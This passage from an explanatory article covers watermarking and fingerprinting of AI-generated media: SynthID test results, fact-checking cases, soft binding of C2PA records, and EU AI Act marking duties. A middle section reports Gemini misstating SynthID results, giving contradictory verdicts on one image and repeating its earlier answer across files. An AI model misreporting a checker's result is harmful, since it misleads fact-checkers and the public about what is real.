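A watermark in the soundtrack can survive even if the one in the picture does not. In the same benchmark, the base version of the audio watermark AudioSeal kept 99.9% of its bits after conversion to an 8 kHz sampling rate and back, which preserves roughly what a phone line does. A newer streaming version did no better than chance because most of its signal was above 4 kHz, which this conversion removes. Neither version was built to withstand every edit, and AudioSeal's message did not survive changes of pitch or speed.

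These tests cover ordinary processing, but researchers have shown that people can also deliberately remove invisible watermarks or stop a decoder from finding them. Gowal and colleagues consider perfect security impossible and aim to make attacks difficult and expensive. They also treat forgery as a threat, since a false watermark could make real footage look AI-generated.

### SynthID's successes

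SynthID scored very high on still images in Google DeepMind's own tests. Gowal and colleagues tested SynthID-O, a version available to partner companies, on 10,000 photographs with 30 kinds of alteration. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it detected 99.98% of marked images when the strength of each alteration varied at random, and 99.72% when every alteration was at its most severe. The best rival detected 90.6% and 83.4%, respectively. These results don't show how well SynthID works on re-encoded video.

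Fact-checkers have found Google's SynthID watermark in images that had already spread widely. In July 2026, Snopes used it to expose a fake picture of US Senator Mitch McConnell in a hospital bed. The picture was easier to believe because McConnell had gone to hospital in June and had rarely appeared in public since. According to TNW's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake* (2026), the watermark survived after people took screenshots of the image and shared them on Reddit and X. eWeek's *Google SynthID Helped Expose a Viral McConnell Deepfake* (2026) describes the case as an unusual real-world demonstration of the technology.

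OpenAI began adding SynthID to its images in May 2026 and to supported audio in July. In September, Full Fact's *AI image of Shabana Mahmood wearing keffiyeh headscarf circulating online* (2026) reported that a picture of the British home secretary carried a SynthID watermark identifying it as made with OpenAI's tools.

Such cases show that the mark can survive sharing, but not how often it does, because fact-checkers rarely learn that a picture once had a watermark if they can't find it. A check also can't identify images from generators that don't add the mark. A SynthID check found no mark in the Pontianak fake, for example, but its maker may have used a tool that doesn't add one. Even images from two companies that use SynthID may need separate checks. In July 2026, Google's chatbot Gemini recognised only marks from Google's tools, and OpenAI had its own website for checking marks from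 OpenAI's tools.

### Errors by the watermark and errors by the chatbot

Google tells the public to check for SynthID by uploading a file to Gemini and asking. The answer may be wrong because the file has lost its watermark, the decoder has misread the file, or the chatbot has misreported the decoder's result.

In January 2026, the White House posted a picture on X of the activist Nekima Levy Armstrong crying during her arrest. Less than an hour earlier, the homeland security secretary had posted the same scene with Levy Armstrong looking calm. The Intercept's *Google’s AI Detection Tool Can’t Decide* (2026) describes three answers from Gemini about the crying version:

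| Check | Gemini's answer |
|---|---|
| First | SynthID indicates that Google's AI made or changed the picture |
| Second | The picture is an authentic photograph (no mention of SynthID) |
| Third | SynthID indicates that Google's AI did not make the picture |

The second answer was plainly a chatbot error. Gemini didn't report a SynthID result, and it described Levy Armstrong as stoic although the question was about the crying version. The contradiction between the first and third answers is harder to explain. Either the first check found a watermark that wasn't there, the third missed a real one, or Gemini misreported one of the results. Google couldn't reproduce the first answer and gave no explanation, and The Intercept hadn't kept the exact wording of its question. The White House didn't dispute that somebody had altered the picture, so the only open question was whether Google's AI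 had done it.

In *Warning*, Schenk documents a clearer chatbot fault from July 2026. Lead Stories staff uploaded a real file and an AI-generated one to the same Gemini chat, in both orders, using photographs and then videos. Gemini always repeated its conclusion about the first file when asked about the second, so it missed the watermark in a fake that followed a real file and reported one in real footage that followed a fake. Schenk advised users to start a new chat for each file. On July 16, Google said it had fixed the fault worldwide, and Lead Stories' tests supported this. The fault doesn't easily explain The Intercept's results, because it would make Gemini repeat an answer rather than reverse it.

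In October 2026, Full Fact (2026) reported that Google's checker had labelled five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although the people who posted them said they weren't. Google updated the detector after the investigation, which suggests a fault in the checking system itself. That would be more serious than a chatbot mixing up two files. But five selected images are not enough to estimate an error rate, and the people who posted them may not have known about every edit. If somebody had used a Google AI tool to brighten a photograph, "made or edited" could be literally correct.

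A fact-checker can reduce these risks by using a standalone checker where one exists, saving the question and the full answer, and repeating the check in a new session. These steps would not correct a decoder that makes the same mistake every time.

### How soft binding recovers a lost record

A watermark can also help a fact-checker recover a C2PA record that a platform removed. Suppose the passer-by's phone had signed the warehouse fire video, put an identifier in a watermark, and stored a copy of the record online. The fact-checker's software could read the identifier from the TikTok copy and use it to request the record. If the phone had added no watermark, a service could compute a fingerprint, a compact description of the picture's content, and search for the closest match among stored fingerprints. Computing a fingerprint doesn't change the file, so this method works for old footage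 too.

Recovering an unknown identifier from a watermark is harder than checking for an expected message. After JPEG compression at quality 75, a PixelSeal watermark at a weak setting kept 98.8% of its bits, and every image passed the test against the expected message. But all 256 bits were correct in only 32% of the images. To identify images reliably, a service needs a stronger watermark, error correction or a comparison with every stored identifier.

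Watermarks and fingerprints fail on some different files, so a service can identify more images by using both. Across 35 kinds of processing, Kazempourradi and colleagues recovered the identifier from 62% of images with the TrustMark watermark and found the right image for 61% with a fingerprint based on DINOv2, a general image model. At least one method worked for 69%. The service should compute the fingerprint after adding the watermark, because the watermark changes the image slightly, which can prevent a match. With ISCC, a standard fingerprint, 62% of the watermarked images no longer matched their unmarked originals.

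A fingerprint search is more likely to return a wrong match as the collection grows. If each comparison has a false-match probability $p$ and there are $N$ stored records, an unregistered file produces $Np$ false matches on average. If $p$ is one in ten million, a collection of 100,000 records would produce about one false match per hundred unregistered files, and a collection of ten million would produce about one per file.

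Near-copies are the files most likely to produce false matches. Kazempourradi and colleagues used a catalogue of product photographs in which the same design appeared on different items. When they counted these variants as separate images, the best fingerprint could identify fewer than a quarter of the altered images without exceeding the limit on false matches. A fixed security camera could cause the same problem, since its recordings from two quiet nights may look almost identical. Short watermark messages can also cause false matches. AudioSeal's 16 bits allow only 65,536 identifiers, so in a larger collection some recordings must share one.

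Even a correct match can mislead if someone has edited the copy. Fingerprints are meant to tolerate small changes, and one copy-detection model ranked the original first for 98% of partly altered images. If a forger added a second building to the fire video, the copy could still lead to the passer-by's genuine record. The C2PA specification therefore forbids using a soft binding in place of the hash that ties a record to its exact file. Kazempourradi and colleagues recommend treating a match as a pointer to a possible record, never as proof that the content is authentic. The fact-checker would need to compare the shared copy with the original, or at least with a thumbnail in the record.

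### What EU law requires

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI to mark the sound, pictures, video and text it produces so that software can recognise them as artificial. The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible. The duty took effect on August 2, 2026, but an amendment in force since July 27 gave providers of systems already on the market until December 2 to comply. The duty now applies to both older and newer systems.

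The Act names no technique and sets no minimum survival rate after re-encoding. The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* gives more detail. Malta's data protection regulator, the IDPC, announced the final version on June 24 in *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026).

The code calls for several layers of marking where no single technique can meet all four requirements. The law firm Freshfields concludes that providers will in practice need at least two machine-readable layers. According to another firm, PLMJ, the options include signed metadata and an invisible watermark that is hard to remove. Fingerprints and logs of generated content can supplement these but aren't enough on their own.

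If a provider uses both signed metadata and a watermark, a fact-checker can still look for the watermark when a platform drops the metadata. But the marking duty applies to providers of generative systems, so it doesn't help identify real footage from a camera that doesn't sign its files. It also doesn't guarantee that the watermark in a particular fake will survive being shared through WhatsApp, X and TikTok.
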